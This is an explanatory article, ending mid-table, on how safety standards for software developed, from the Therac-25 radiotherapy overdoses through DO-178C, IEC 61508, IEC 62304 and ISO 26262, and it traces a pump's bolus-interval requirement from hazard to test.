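# How technical standards catch up with software whose behaviour is not specified in advance

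## What technical standards are and how they bind makers

A technical standard is a published, agreed document that sets requirements or gives guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. For example, standards specify the thread of a screw and the pull that a teddy bear's seam must withstand. The FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, an office of the US medical device regulator, quotes the usual definition, which comes from a vocabulary shared by ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It requires the drafters to reach consensus, a recognised body to approve the result, and the text to provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Reaching consensus is the slow part, because engineers from competing firms, test laboratories and public authorities negotiate the text. As a result, a standard tends to record what an industry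 already knows how to do.

Safety standards for software have long been based on the assumption that someone has written down what the program should do. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise, so a tester can feed in every temperature the sensor can report and check each output. But nobody can write a rule that identifies every pedestrian in a car's camera images, since a person may be crouching, pushing a bicycle or standing half behind a van in the rain. Engineers instead train the detector on a large collection of labelled pictures, and its behaviour results from that training. Standards bodies for aircraft, cars and medical devices now have to decide what to require of software when nobody can write down the correct output for every input, and they are starting from methods that suit the thermostat.

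### Who writes standards

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the committees and vote on the drafts. The IEC handles electrical and electronic matters, and ISO handles most other subjects. They jointly handle information technology, including AI, which is why so many titles in this field begin with "ISO/IEC".

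CEN and CENELEC divide the work in the same way at European level, and a third body, ETSI, covers telecommunications. The international and European texts overlap a good deal. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions on AI standards that the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets a European standard refer to an international one or adopt it whole.

Other bodies grew out of a single industry. SAE International began as a society of American automotive engineers and now writes standards for cars and aerospace. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write standards for aviation electronics, and often issue the same text under two numbers. UL started out testing electrical goods for fire insurers, and it still writes standards and tests products against them. None of these bodies can make law, and many depend on selling their standards. ISO (2024) charges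 227 Swiss francs for *ISO/PAS 8800*, its 172-page document on AI in road vehicles.

### Standards, specifications and reports

The "PAS" in that title stands for publicly available specification, which is less than a full International Standard, ISO's main product. A PAS meets an urgent market need. It requires consensus only within a working group or an outside organisation, and it lasts six years at most, after which ISO converts or withdraws it. When the technical work is still developing, or members cannot yet agree on a standard, ISO can issue a technical specification. Firms can use it at once and send back comments, and ISO may later turn it into a standard. A technical report contains no requirements, so a claim to comply with one is meaningless. It collects survey data, experimental results or information on the state of the art.

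These ranks roughly indicate how settled a subject is. ISO published *ISO/PAS 8800* in December 2024 and already marks it for revision in its catalogue. Car makers evidently wanted something to work from before the field was ready for a full standard.

### How a voluntary document gains force

World trade law defines standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory, as a handbook from the American National Standards Institute explains (ANSI, 2022). But the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and are suitable.

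The most direct way to make a standard binding is to write it into a statute. ASTM International, a private American body, publishes a toy standard called F963. The US Congress made it compulsory in 2008, and the federal consumer safety regulator, the CPSC, enforces it. The regulation specifies the edition, so a toy made after 20 April 2024 must meet the 2023 text. The mandate excludes sections that restate other federal rules, such as the one on flammability, because those rules already apply.

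A regulator can also recognise a standard without imposing it. The FDA keeps a public database of the standards it accepts, in whole or in part, for medical devices. A manufacturer that declares conformity with one of them may submit less test documentation when it seeks permission to sell. Unless a regulation incorporates the standard by reference, the manufacturer may ignore it, but must then persuade the reviewers with its own evidence.

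Where the law does not require makers to follow a standard, contracts often do. A car company can write a standard into its order for brake controllers, and a supplier that departs from it is then in breach of contract. Courts also use standards as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, so a firm that did not follow its industry's accepted standard will have difficulty justifying that choice after an accident.

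### Presumption of conformity: the case of a toy

In the European Union, the legislature sets safety requirements for products such as toys and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), which governs toys until August 2030, traces this division to a 1985 Council resolution on a "New Approach" to product rules. Its successor, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), keeps the division. It requires, for example, that toys for children under three, and any detachable parts, be too big for the child to swallow or inhale.

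That tells the maker of the bear what to achieve, but not how big a part must be or how firmly an eye or a seam has to hold. The European standard EN 71-1 sets the numbers. Under the 2011 edition, any part that comes off in the prescribed tests must not fit inside the small parts cylinder, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Toy Safety*. The Belgian testing centre Centexbel says this cylinder is a gauge that imitates the dimensions of a small child's throat. For a bear with fibrous stuffing and no small parts inside, the tester pulls the seam with a force of 70 newtons and then tries to push a 12-millimetre probe, about the width of two small fingers, into the gap. The bear fails if the probe goes in further than 6 millimetres.

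EN 71-1 is a harmonised standard, which the European Commission defines as a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI develops at the Commission's request. It gains legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a toy which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a toy's safety has to show that it is unsafe. Publication by CEN alone does not have this effect, which is why the testing company SGS lists "published" and "harmonized" toy standards separately. BSI's *How Standards Become Harmonised Under EU Law* notes that citation does not change the wording of the requirements.

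A maker that has applied cited standards covering all the relevant hazards can check its own production, which makes it cheaper to bring the toy to market. It must send the toy to an independent examiner if no such standard exists, if it followed the standard only in part, or if the Commission cited the standard with a restriction that affects the toy. A maker may still choose another technical solution, but few probably do so without a good reason, given the cost and delay of an outside examination.

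The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, warns that even a cited standard may omit something necessary. A member state or the Commission can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. The Commission used this power in September 2025 for wave rollers, a type of ride-on toy. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025) made the change by amending the official list of toy standards in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/740* (2023). The seam test for stuffed toys has a similar origin. Some member states had accident data which, in their view, showed that children could choke on clumps of stuffing, and CEN changed the standard after they pressed the point. Manufacturers in China complained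 about the cost. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the 2025 regulation allows the Commission, in exceptional cases, to adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The case arose from a dispute between James Elliott, an Irish building firm, and its supplier over crushed stone. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle the contract claim, so the Irish courts could judge for themselves whether the stone was fit to sell.

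If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure of the four standards they had requested (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024). The European standards bodies replied the same day, in CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), that their copyright survives. The legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, asks what the ruling means for the future of European standardisation, a practical worry because sales help pay for the drafting. ISO and the IEC have also gone to court, and In Compliance Magazine's *EU Harmonized EN EMC Standards* described that litigation as ongoing in July 2026.

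The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on the same mechanism for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and several other subjects. These rules can apply even to a teddy bear. The 2025 toy regulation sets no specific requirements for hazards from AI in toys and leaves them to the AI Act. A talking bear can pass the cylinder and probe tests, which don't check what it tells the child.

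### Faults, specifications and two kinds of requirement

The small parts cylinder sets an outcome requirement, which governs how the finished product must behave. A tester can check it with the toy and the gauge, without knowing how the factory works. A process requirement governs what the maker must do and record while building the product. Toy law includes this kind too, since manufacturers must analyse a toy's hazards before selling it and keep the analysis on file. Trade law leans towards outcome requirements, and the WTO agreement asks governments to regulate by performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". Medical device standards mix the two. Draft FDA guidance quoted by the National Law Review lists test methods and pass/fail criteria alongside processes for managing risk. Software standards consist largely of process requirements because of the way software fails.

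Nobody can predict when a particular thermostat relay will wear out and stick, but an engineer can estimate how often relays fail by running a thousand of them for a year and counting the failures. Such failures are called random, and duplication is a good defence against them. If each of two relays has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 1,000,000.

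A systematic fault is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and every copy of the product contains it. Software faults are systematic because code does not wear out. If a programmer types "above 19" where the rule was "below 19", every thermostat running that program heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones cold. A second thermostat with the same program makes the same error at the same moment, so the multiplication above no longer applies.

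To find such a fault, someone has to compare the program with a specification, which is a statement of what a component must do for each kind of input, complete enough to check against. The thermostat's single line qualifies. For the pedestrian detector, an engineer might write "detect every person within 50 metres", but a tester can't use that to decide the right answer for an unlabelled image, because it doesn't specify how to recognise a person. The detector is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its makers can run it on 10,000 labelled pictures and count the misses, which gives an error rate for those pictures and for streets that resemble them.

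If the detector then missed a woman with a pram, every car with the same software would miss her in the same image, which looks like a systematic fault. Yet a reviewer could read all the code and find no line to correct, and the engineers might have followed their plan exactly. The scope of *ISO/PAS 8800* lists random hardware errors and systematic errors as causes of unsafe behaviour in a car's AI, and lists "output insufficiencies" separately. Missing the pedestrian seems to be an output insufficiency.

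## How software was brought under safety standards

By 1980 engineers had an established way to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of relays, valves and switches. They drew a "fault tree" to show which failures could lead to the accident. Where either of two failures was enough to cause it, they added the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. Where both failures were needed, they multiplied them. Software faults are systematic rather than random, so engineers had no failure rate to enter for a computer.

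A Canadian maker of radiotherapy machines avoided the difficulty of accounting for software in a fault tree by leaving out the program's own mistakes and making up a failure probability.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, released the Therac-25 in late 1982. The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing reduced it to a safe level before it reached the patient.

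AECL had built two earlier models around machines that could work without a computer. One of them, the Therac-20, kept independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stopped the beam if something was out of position. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct how AECL developed the next model, the Therac-25. AECL left out many of these safeguards and relied on software instead. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation, and reused routines from the older models.

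AECL drew up a fault tree for its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in March 1983. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They noted, correctly, that software does not wear out, and so counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbance. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and did not justify the figure.

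Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines massively overdosed six people. A typical single dose was about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). The hospital physicist later estimated that the first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. Seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario, a machine stopped after five seconds and its screen showed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept pressing it until the machine shut down for good. The patient there probably received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

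AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, Leveson suggests that this number may have come from the typical failure probability of a microswitch, about 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the estimated risk by that figure to account for one more safeguard would make it 100,000 times smaller. That calculation left out the software, which Leveson and Turner think was probably at fault in Hamilton too. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange striped burn that December, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of the promised improvement, and AECL wrote to them that its machine could not have caused the injury.

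The cause began to emerge in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too low a dose. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst while he was trying to get off the table. Three weeks later the same keystrokes led to another man's overdose, and both men died as a result.

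Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message at will, and found that it appeared only when she edited quickly. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and checked for changes to the prescription only near the start of those eight seconds. If the operator finished her correction within that time, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first. As a first remedy, AECL asked hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch.

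In January 1987 a different fault led to an overdose of a second patient in Yakima. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. The code added one to this variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed number. The variable could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with an ordinary light.

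The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because it contained the same error that killed the Tyler patients but also had protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses blew whenever a new class arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways. The circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt.

Leveson points out that the Therac-25's software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, a record AECL mistook for safety. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on two bugs, because AECL had no proper procedure for following up reports of injuries and had made the software a single point of failure. The accidents were also unusual in involving coding errors. Most computer-related accidents, they write, result from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to consider some state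 of the system.

### What the regulators asked for

The FDA had let AECL sell the Therac-25 after a simple notification, which was allowed for devices substantially equivalent to something already on the market. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. It asked for the revised software requirements, a description of how AECL developed its software, an analysis of how the changes would affect the rest of the program, and a test plan. AECL replied that no single test plan existed, because it had "tested and exercised" hardware and software together over many years. The FDA insisted on rigorous testing after every future modification.

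After the second Yakima overdose, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL's final plan, its fifth revision, in July 1987, added an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller, a senior FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

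In its revised safety analysis, AECL assigned the same "generic failure rate" to every software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning the same probability to every possible fault in a car. They think better of AECL's decision to fit interlocks that did not depend on the computer where an outside consultant could not gain enough confidence in the code.

From 1990 the law also required hospitals to report injuries from medical devices. Previously only manufacturers and importers had to report them, and government auditors had found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. The FDA also extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. Thirty years after the accidents, however, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups still in use.

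### Aviation chooses process

The aviation industry had begun to write rules for software before any of this happened. RTCA set up a committee on digital avionics software in May 1980, and by October EUROCAE had a document ready to publish. EUROCAE held it back so that the two bodies could agree on common guidance, and DO-178 appeared in January 1982. An appendix to the third version, DO-178B, gives this history (RTCA, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, 1992).

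The first version of DO-178, the standard for airborne software, was a collection of good practice. According to a Boeing engineer's talk, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), it asked applicants to meet its intent but gave no specific objectives or advice on how to succeed. It did not discuss the software process, and nobody was sure which documents the authorities needed to see.

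DO-178A followed in 1985 with rigorous requirements for process and documentation. Many companies new to avionics software did not understand how to meet them, and Elliott reports that whole projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other. The sources disagree about when the standard began to require more work for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Elliott finds three tiers of criticality in the 1982 text, while *Introduction to DO-178C*, from the verification company Rapita Systems, attributes the idea to the 1985 revision.

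In early 1989 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, asked RTCA for another revision of DO-178. DO-178B, approved on 1 December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It sets objectives for planning, writing requirements, design, coding, testing and controlling changes, and specifies the records that show a maker has met them. The objectives that apply depend on which of five levels the software is assigned, from A for software that could contribute to the loss of the aircraft to E for software with no effect on safety. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. DO-178B avoids "shall" and "must" because the guidance was not law and an applicant could propose other methods.

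RTCA also stated that developing software to one of these levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", although an engineer used to fault trees would be most likely to read the levels that way. The people assessing the whole aircraft can't use a level as they would use a failure rate for hardware. The committee had looked for a way to estimate how likely errors were to remain after verification, and concluded that no available method gave results it could trust to the degree it needed. Its members included Leveson and Bev Littlewood of the Centre for Software Reliability, who had both thought about such numbers.

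The RTCA committee was just as cautious about having two teams write separate programs for the same function in the hope that they would make different mistakes. It accepted this as extra protection but warned that the degree of protection "is not usually measurable". A maker could, however, do less work on a component if a separate monitor guarded against its dangerous failures and met the software level required for the worst of them. Unlike AECL's 1983 analysis, this rule gave the maker credit for keeping an independent safeguard.

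The argument for regulating process therefore rests partly on what the industry cannot measure. Rapita Systems explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the industry requires activities that should find and remove them. In the talk *Scientific Certification*, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, says that because makers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, they "show how hard we've tried", and try harder for critical components. Rushby saw little evidence about which of the prescribed techniques worked, or that doing more of them was better.

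### A general standard for industry

Factories had the same difficulty as aircraft makers once programmable controllers began to replace relays. In 1987 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published two volumes of guidelines, *Programmable Electronic Systems in Safety Related Applications*. Engineers were to judge a system by its configuration, reliability and quality. Reliability covered random hardware failures, for which the existing calculations still worked. For mistakes in specification, design and code, the guidelines relied on checklists about the quality of the work.

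The configuration rules covered what the checklists missed. Under one rule, a software fault in a single channel (a self-contained chain from sensor to controller to switch) should not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the whole system. The Therac-25, as AECL first sold it, would have broken this rule.

By November 1991, an IEC committee had drafted a standard on software safety for industry in general. RTCA's committee compared the draft with its own guidelines, DO-178B, and concluded that they generally satisfied the draft's intent. The IEC published four of the seven parts of the finished standard, IEC 61508, in 1998, including the one on software, and the other three in 2000. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems from the first concept and hazard analysis to decommissioning. The IEC intended other committees to adapt it to their own industries.

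IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each corresponding to a range of failure rates for a safety function. At level three, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously once in every 10 million to 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate how much random hardware failures contribute to that rate. The standard treats software faults as systematic and holds that nobody can accurately predict how often they will cause failures, so for software it lists recommended techniques for each level. The failure rates can therefore mislead readers about software. A program developed for level three has been through a demanding process, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in 10 million hours.

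### Medical devices and cars

The IEC's long-standing general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, relied largely on tests of the finished product. In 1996 the IEC added IEC 60601-1-4, which covered devices containing programmable electronics. The new standard held that tests of a finished device could not by themselves establish the safety of something so complex. It required the maker to manage risks throughout a defined development lifecycle and to keep a file showing how it had done so. Much of this resembles what the FDA had struggled to get from AECL ten years earlier.

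IEC 62304, published in 2006, deals specifically with medical device software. It sets out processes for development, maintenance, risk management, version control and problem handling, and it applies even where the software is the whole device. The maker puts its software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The higher classes require more detailed design and checking.

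Under the 2006 edition, a manufacturer choosing the class must assume that any software failure that could lead to a hazard has a probability of 100 percent. AECL could not then have written 10⁻¹¹ next to "Computer selects wrong energy", and would have had to consider what happened to the patient when the computer did so. The edition also lets a manufacturer lower the class by one step if a hardware safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep their interlocks.

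Car makers could have used IEC 61508 unchanged, but it suited them poorly. It was designed for plants with separate safety systems, which engineers install and then check on site. A car maker has to establish that a design is safe before mass production, buys many of the parts from suppliers, and has to allow for a driver who may or may not be able to prevent an accident. ISO published ISO 26262, its adaptation for passenger cars, in November 2011, except for Part 10, which contains guidance and followed in 2012.

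The new standard grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. For the highest grade, random hardware failures must not violate the safety goal as often as once in 100 million hours. ISO set no such rate for software. Like the IEC, it prescribed methods for specifying, designing and testing it, which become stricter as the grade rises.

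### DO-178C and its supplements

By the early 2000s programmers were using techniques that DO-178B barely covered. RTCA and EUROCAE formed a new joint committee in 2005. It was told to change the core document as little as possible and hoped to finish in 2008, according to *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. The committee put the new techniques into supplements, which add to or change the core document's objectives for makers who use those techniques. Other makers can ignore the supplements. RTCA's DO-178C, three supplements and DO-330, a separate document on approving software tools, are all dated 13 December 2011.

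DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers draw the intended behaviour as a diagram that a computer can simulate and often turn into code. It can be hard to tell whether such a model is a requirement or a design, so the supplement requires the developer to declare which it is. Reviewers then know what to check it against.

Formal methods, the subject of DO-333, use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every possible input. Under DO-178B, a thorough proof could already be considered equivalent to checking a system exhaustively against its requirements. But proof was listed among the "alternative methods", so applicants had to persuade the authority that it deserved any credit, and many of DO-178B's objectives referred explicitly to tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) records that users complained to RTCA and EUROCAE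 about the lack of objective criteria for judging a formal methods project. DO-333 supplies objectives for such projects and allows proof to replace some of the testing.

Object-oriented programming, in which programmers build new components by extending old ones, caused the most trouble. A group from NASA, Boeing and other organisations worked on a handbook from 2000 to 2005, and the new committee first expected to turn it into a supplement with light editing. Elliott says the subgroup became a "problem child" after two years of little progress, until new members abandoned the handbook and started again from the theory of data types.

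Elliott illustrates the danger the subgroup had in mind with a basic speed controller. The controller guarantees that the speed is above zero once another part of the program has told it to accelerate, so the program can safely divide a distance by the speed to get a travel time. A programmer then extends the controller with an automatic version that takes a target speed and ignores the old command. The rest of the program still sends that command, the speed stays at zero, and the division fails. The subgroup adopted a principle from the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, under which anything provable about the original component must also hold for every extension of it.

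The core changed much less. *What is DO-178C?*, by the programming-tool supplier AdaCore, calls its revisions "relatively modest". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, puts most of the changes in a middle category, for those that call for new checks but leave the basic concepts alone. The agency's later circular, *AC 20-115D*, also gives guidance on using existing DO-178B processes for new software.

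The drafters could leave so much of the core unchanged because all three techniques still depend on requirements that people have written down. A team that draws a model must show that the model agrees with the requirements for the aircraft system, and a team that proves a theorem about its code must first state the property it wants to prove.

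## How a lifecycle-process standard works

A lifecycle-process standard consists mainly of process requirements, which cover a program from its first plan to its retirement. Examples are IEC 62304, DO-178C, and the software parts of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Each divides the work into steps. At every step, the maker works out the record of an earlier step in more detail, writes down the result, and has someone compare it with the earlier record.

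Engineers usually draw the steps as a V. They work down the left arm, turning the requirements for the whole product into a software design and then into code. They work up the right arm, testing single units of code, then groups of units, then the complete software. Each kind of test checks the work at the same height on the left arm. The clauses of IEC 62304, as listed by the Johner Institute, a German medical-device consultancy, follow this pattern. Tests of the whole software system check the requirements, integration tests check the architecture, and unit verification checks the detailed design.

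The V shows what to compare with what, but makers do not have to follow its steps in order. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) notes that aircraft software teams may work in sequence, in short repeated cycles or from models, as long as they keep the links between requirements, code and tests. The Johner Institute complains that the chapter order in IEC 62304 still suggests a fixed sequence, in which a maker would choose its tools before knowing what the software had to do.

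The maker sets out its choice of tools and methods in the development plan, which is the first record. DO-178C leaves much of the plan's content to the maker. It separates objectives, which the maker has to meet, from activities, which are ways of meeting them. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that an applicant should satisfy every objective for its software's level and produce all the records that demonstrate this.

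### From a hazard to a requirement

Hospitals use patient-controlled analgesia pumps to relieve severe pain. The pump feeds an opioid such as morphine into a vein at a steady rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much opioid can stop the patient's breathing. Manufacturers keep the requirements for their pumps confidential, so Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) sets out requirements for an imaginary one. No doctor has reviewed the document, and it warns readers not to build real pumps from it, but it is detailed enough for a reader to trace one danger from the patient to the code.

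The work starts with a hazard analysis. Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that distinguishes the harm to the patient from the hazard that could cause it, the situation that exposes the patient to the hazard, and the initiating cause. *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump*, by Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues, applies these terms to the same imaginary pump. The harm is cardiac arrest and the hazard is an opioid overdose. The dangerous situation is that the pump keeps infusing while the patient's breathing gets worse. Initiating causes include a patient pressing the button too often and a badly calibrated pump.

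Analysts can work back from the cardiac arrest to the button, or forwards from the button through the pump's calculation of a new flow rate and its command to the motor. They estimate the risk of each dangerous situation from the probability and severity of harm, then decide how to reduce it. They can't remove the opioid, because it is the treatment, so they limit how much the patient can receive in a given period. They record the hazards, causes and controls in a table, and its reviewers need to understand pain treatment as well as software.

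The maker next chooses a safety class. Software that controls the dose could contribute to a death, so it belongs in class C, the highest in IEC 62304. The standard assumes that the software will fail, so good reliability does not lower the class. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook the accompanying explanation that this assumption applies only when choosing the class.

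A safeguard outside the software could lower the class, but this pump has none that clearly works against doses given too early. One component compares the measured flow with the flow ordered by the control software. If the software wrongly orders a bolus after two minutes, the drug flows at the ordered rate and the comparison detects no error. A separate monitor of the patient's breathing could stop the pump, but the pump must also work when no monitor is connected. According to the Johner Institute, the class of the most dangerous component applies to the whole software system, so the dosing code makes the rest class C too.

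The limit on early doses then becomes a numbered requirement, R5.2.0(3). The pump must not deliver boluses at the patient's request more often than the physician's prescribed minimum interval allows. A typical prescription might allow one milligram every six minutes. IEC 62304 requires the maker to check that its requirements do not contradict each other, can be tested, and include the controls from the hazard analysis. A careful reviewer would return R5.2.0(3) for clarification because it does not specify whether the interval runs from the start or the end of the previous bolus.

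The requirements specification is supposed to guide developers and satisfy reviewers, but it does not always do both. The Johner Institute blames the standard's muddled list of what a specification should contain, and reports that even some large companies write one version for auditors and another for developers.

### From the requirement to a test

The architects of the pump's software divide it into components and assign each requirement to at least one of them. They assign the requirement for a minimum time between doses to a small component called the Patient Bolus Checker. In a class C product, the maker also writes a detailed design for each unit, the smallest piece of software that the maker treats separately. The design for the Patient Bolus Checker would specify where the program stores the time of the last bolus and what it does when the patient presses the button too early. Kansas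 State University specifies that the program should refuse the dose, sound and display a warning, and record the event.

The programmer can write the central rule in one line, which allows the bolus if at least the prescribed minimum time has passed since the last one. Another engineer checks the code against the design and signs a record of the review.

The tester works from the requirement, not the code. If the prescribed minimum between boluses is six minutes, it is sensible to run three separate tests, pressing the button 5 minutes 59 seconds, exactly 6 minutes, and 6 minutes 1 second after the last bolus. The pump should refuse the first request and grant the other two. These tests follow the advice in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) to test any numerical comparison just below, at and just above the point where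 the answer changes. Tests at one minute and one hour would pass even if the unit ignored the prescription and always waited two minutes.

Later tests combine the checker with the component that sets the flow rate. Finally, someone presses the real button on a complete pump and measures what comes out of the tube. The record of each test includes a written procedure, an expected result and the actual result.

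Several people check these records. For some objectives, DO-178C requires "independence", meaning the person who verifies an item must not be the one who produced it. Quality assurance staff check whether everyone followed the plan. Assessors from outside the company come last. The certification authority assesses an aircraft, and the FDA or, in Europe, a notified body (an organisation that a national authority appoints to assess products) assesses a medical device. These outside assessors mostly examine plans, reviews and test results, so they depend on the maker's records being complete.

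### Trace links

Traceability is the set of recorded links from each hazard to a requirement, to the design and code that meet it, and to the test that checks it. In the chain below for the early bolus, the test is the illustration above, and the other entries come from the work of Thiagarajan and colleagues and Kansas State University.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and hazard | Cardiac arrest from an overdose of opioid |
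| Initiating cause | The patient presses the bolus button too often |
| Goal for the pump | G2: the patient should not receive a harmful amount of drug |
| Unusual situation to handle | EC1: bolus request too soon |
| Requirement | R5.2.0(3): minimum time between patient-requested boluses |
| Software unit | Patient Bolus Checker |
| Test | Button presses at 5:59, 6:00 and 6:01 |

A reviewer can follow the chain down from a hazard to check whether the maker has dealt with it and tested the result, or up from a unit of code to find out why it exists. If a piece of code has no requirement above it, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the code should not be there. IEC 62304 also includes risk controls in the chain, as MathWorks, a supplier of engineering software, notes in its guide to the standard.

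The links have to be updated when the document changes, as the imaginary pump shows. The description of the Patient Bolus Checker refers to requirement R4.2.0(3), which does not exist. The chapter number is off by one in all the lists that assign requirements to components, probably because someone inserted a chapter and did not update the lists. A reader can still work out the right requirement from its title, but a program that followed only the numbers would find some links broken and others leading to the wrong place, because many of the shifted numbers belong to other requirements. For example, the lists use R5.1.0(1) for measuring the drug flow, but the requirement with that number sets the steady flow rate.

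A second mistake in the document is more dangerous because the link exists but the passages it connects disagree. In one passage, the pump sounds an alarm after 10 seconds if the drug flows too fast during a patient's bolus. The requirement derived from that passage allows 1 minute. A tester who worked from the requirement would pass a pump that waited six times as long as the original passage allowed. Someone has to read both passages to find this mistake, since counting complete links would not reveal it.

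### Changes after release

Suppose a hospital reports that a pump gave a second bolus only two minutes after the first, and that a nurse had switched the pump off and on in between. Under IEC 62304, the maker opens a problem report, investigates, and informs the people affected. The investigator finds that the checker lost the time of the last bolus when the power went off. The code matches its requirement, which does not mention restarts, so the maker has to correct the requirement before the code.

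The maker uses configuration management to keep track of the product during this correction. Every version of every record has an identifier, so the maker can tell which requirements, code and test results belong to the pumps in that hospital. Nobody may change an approved record without an approved request. Here, the request might add a rule that the pump must treat a restart as if it had just given a bolus. The trace links lead from the changed requirement to the Patient Bolus Checker and its tests. The maker revises both, checks whether the new rule creates a new danger, such as leaving a patient in pain after a power cut, and repeats the tests that the change could affect.

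The manufacturer keeps a problem report on file even after correcting the problem, because it must also look for trends across reports. A maintenance plan, written before release, specifies how to collect these reports and decide on changes. The Johner Institute finds that many manufacturers do not understand why the chapters on maintenance and on problem resolution both contain rules for problem reports, or which chapter to follow when a report comes in.

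### How much rigour each grade demands

Few makers could afford to develop all their software as rigorously as the dosing code of an opioid pump. The standards therefore assign software an integrity level based on the harm a failure could cause, and require more work at higher levels. Level A is for the most dangerous software in aircraft but the least dangerous in medical devices and cars, which can confuse people who move between industries.

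| Standard | Grades, from lowest to highest | What determines the grade | What changes with the grade |
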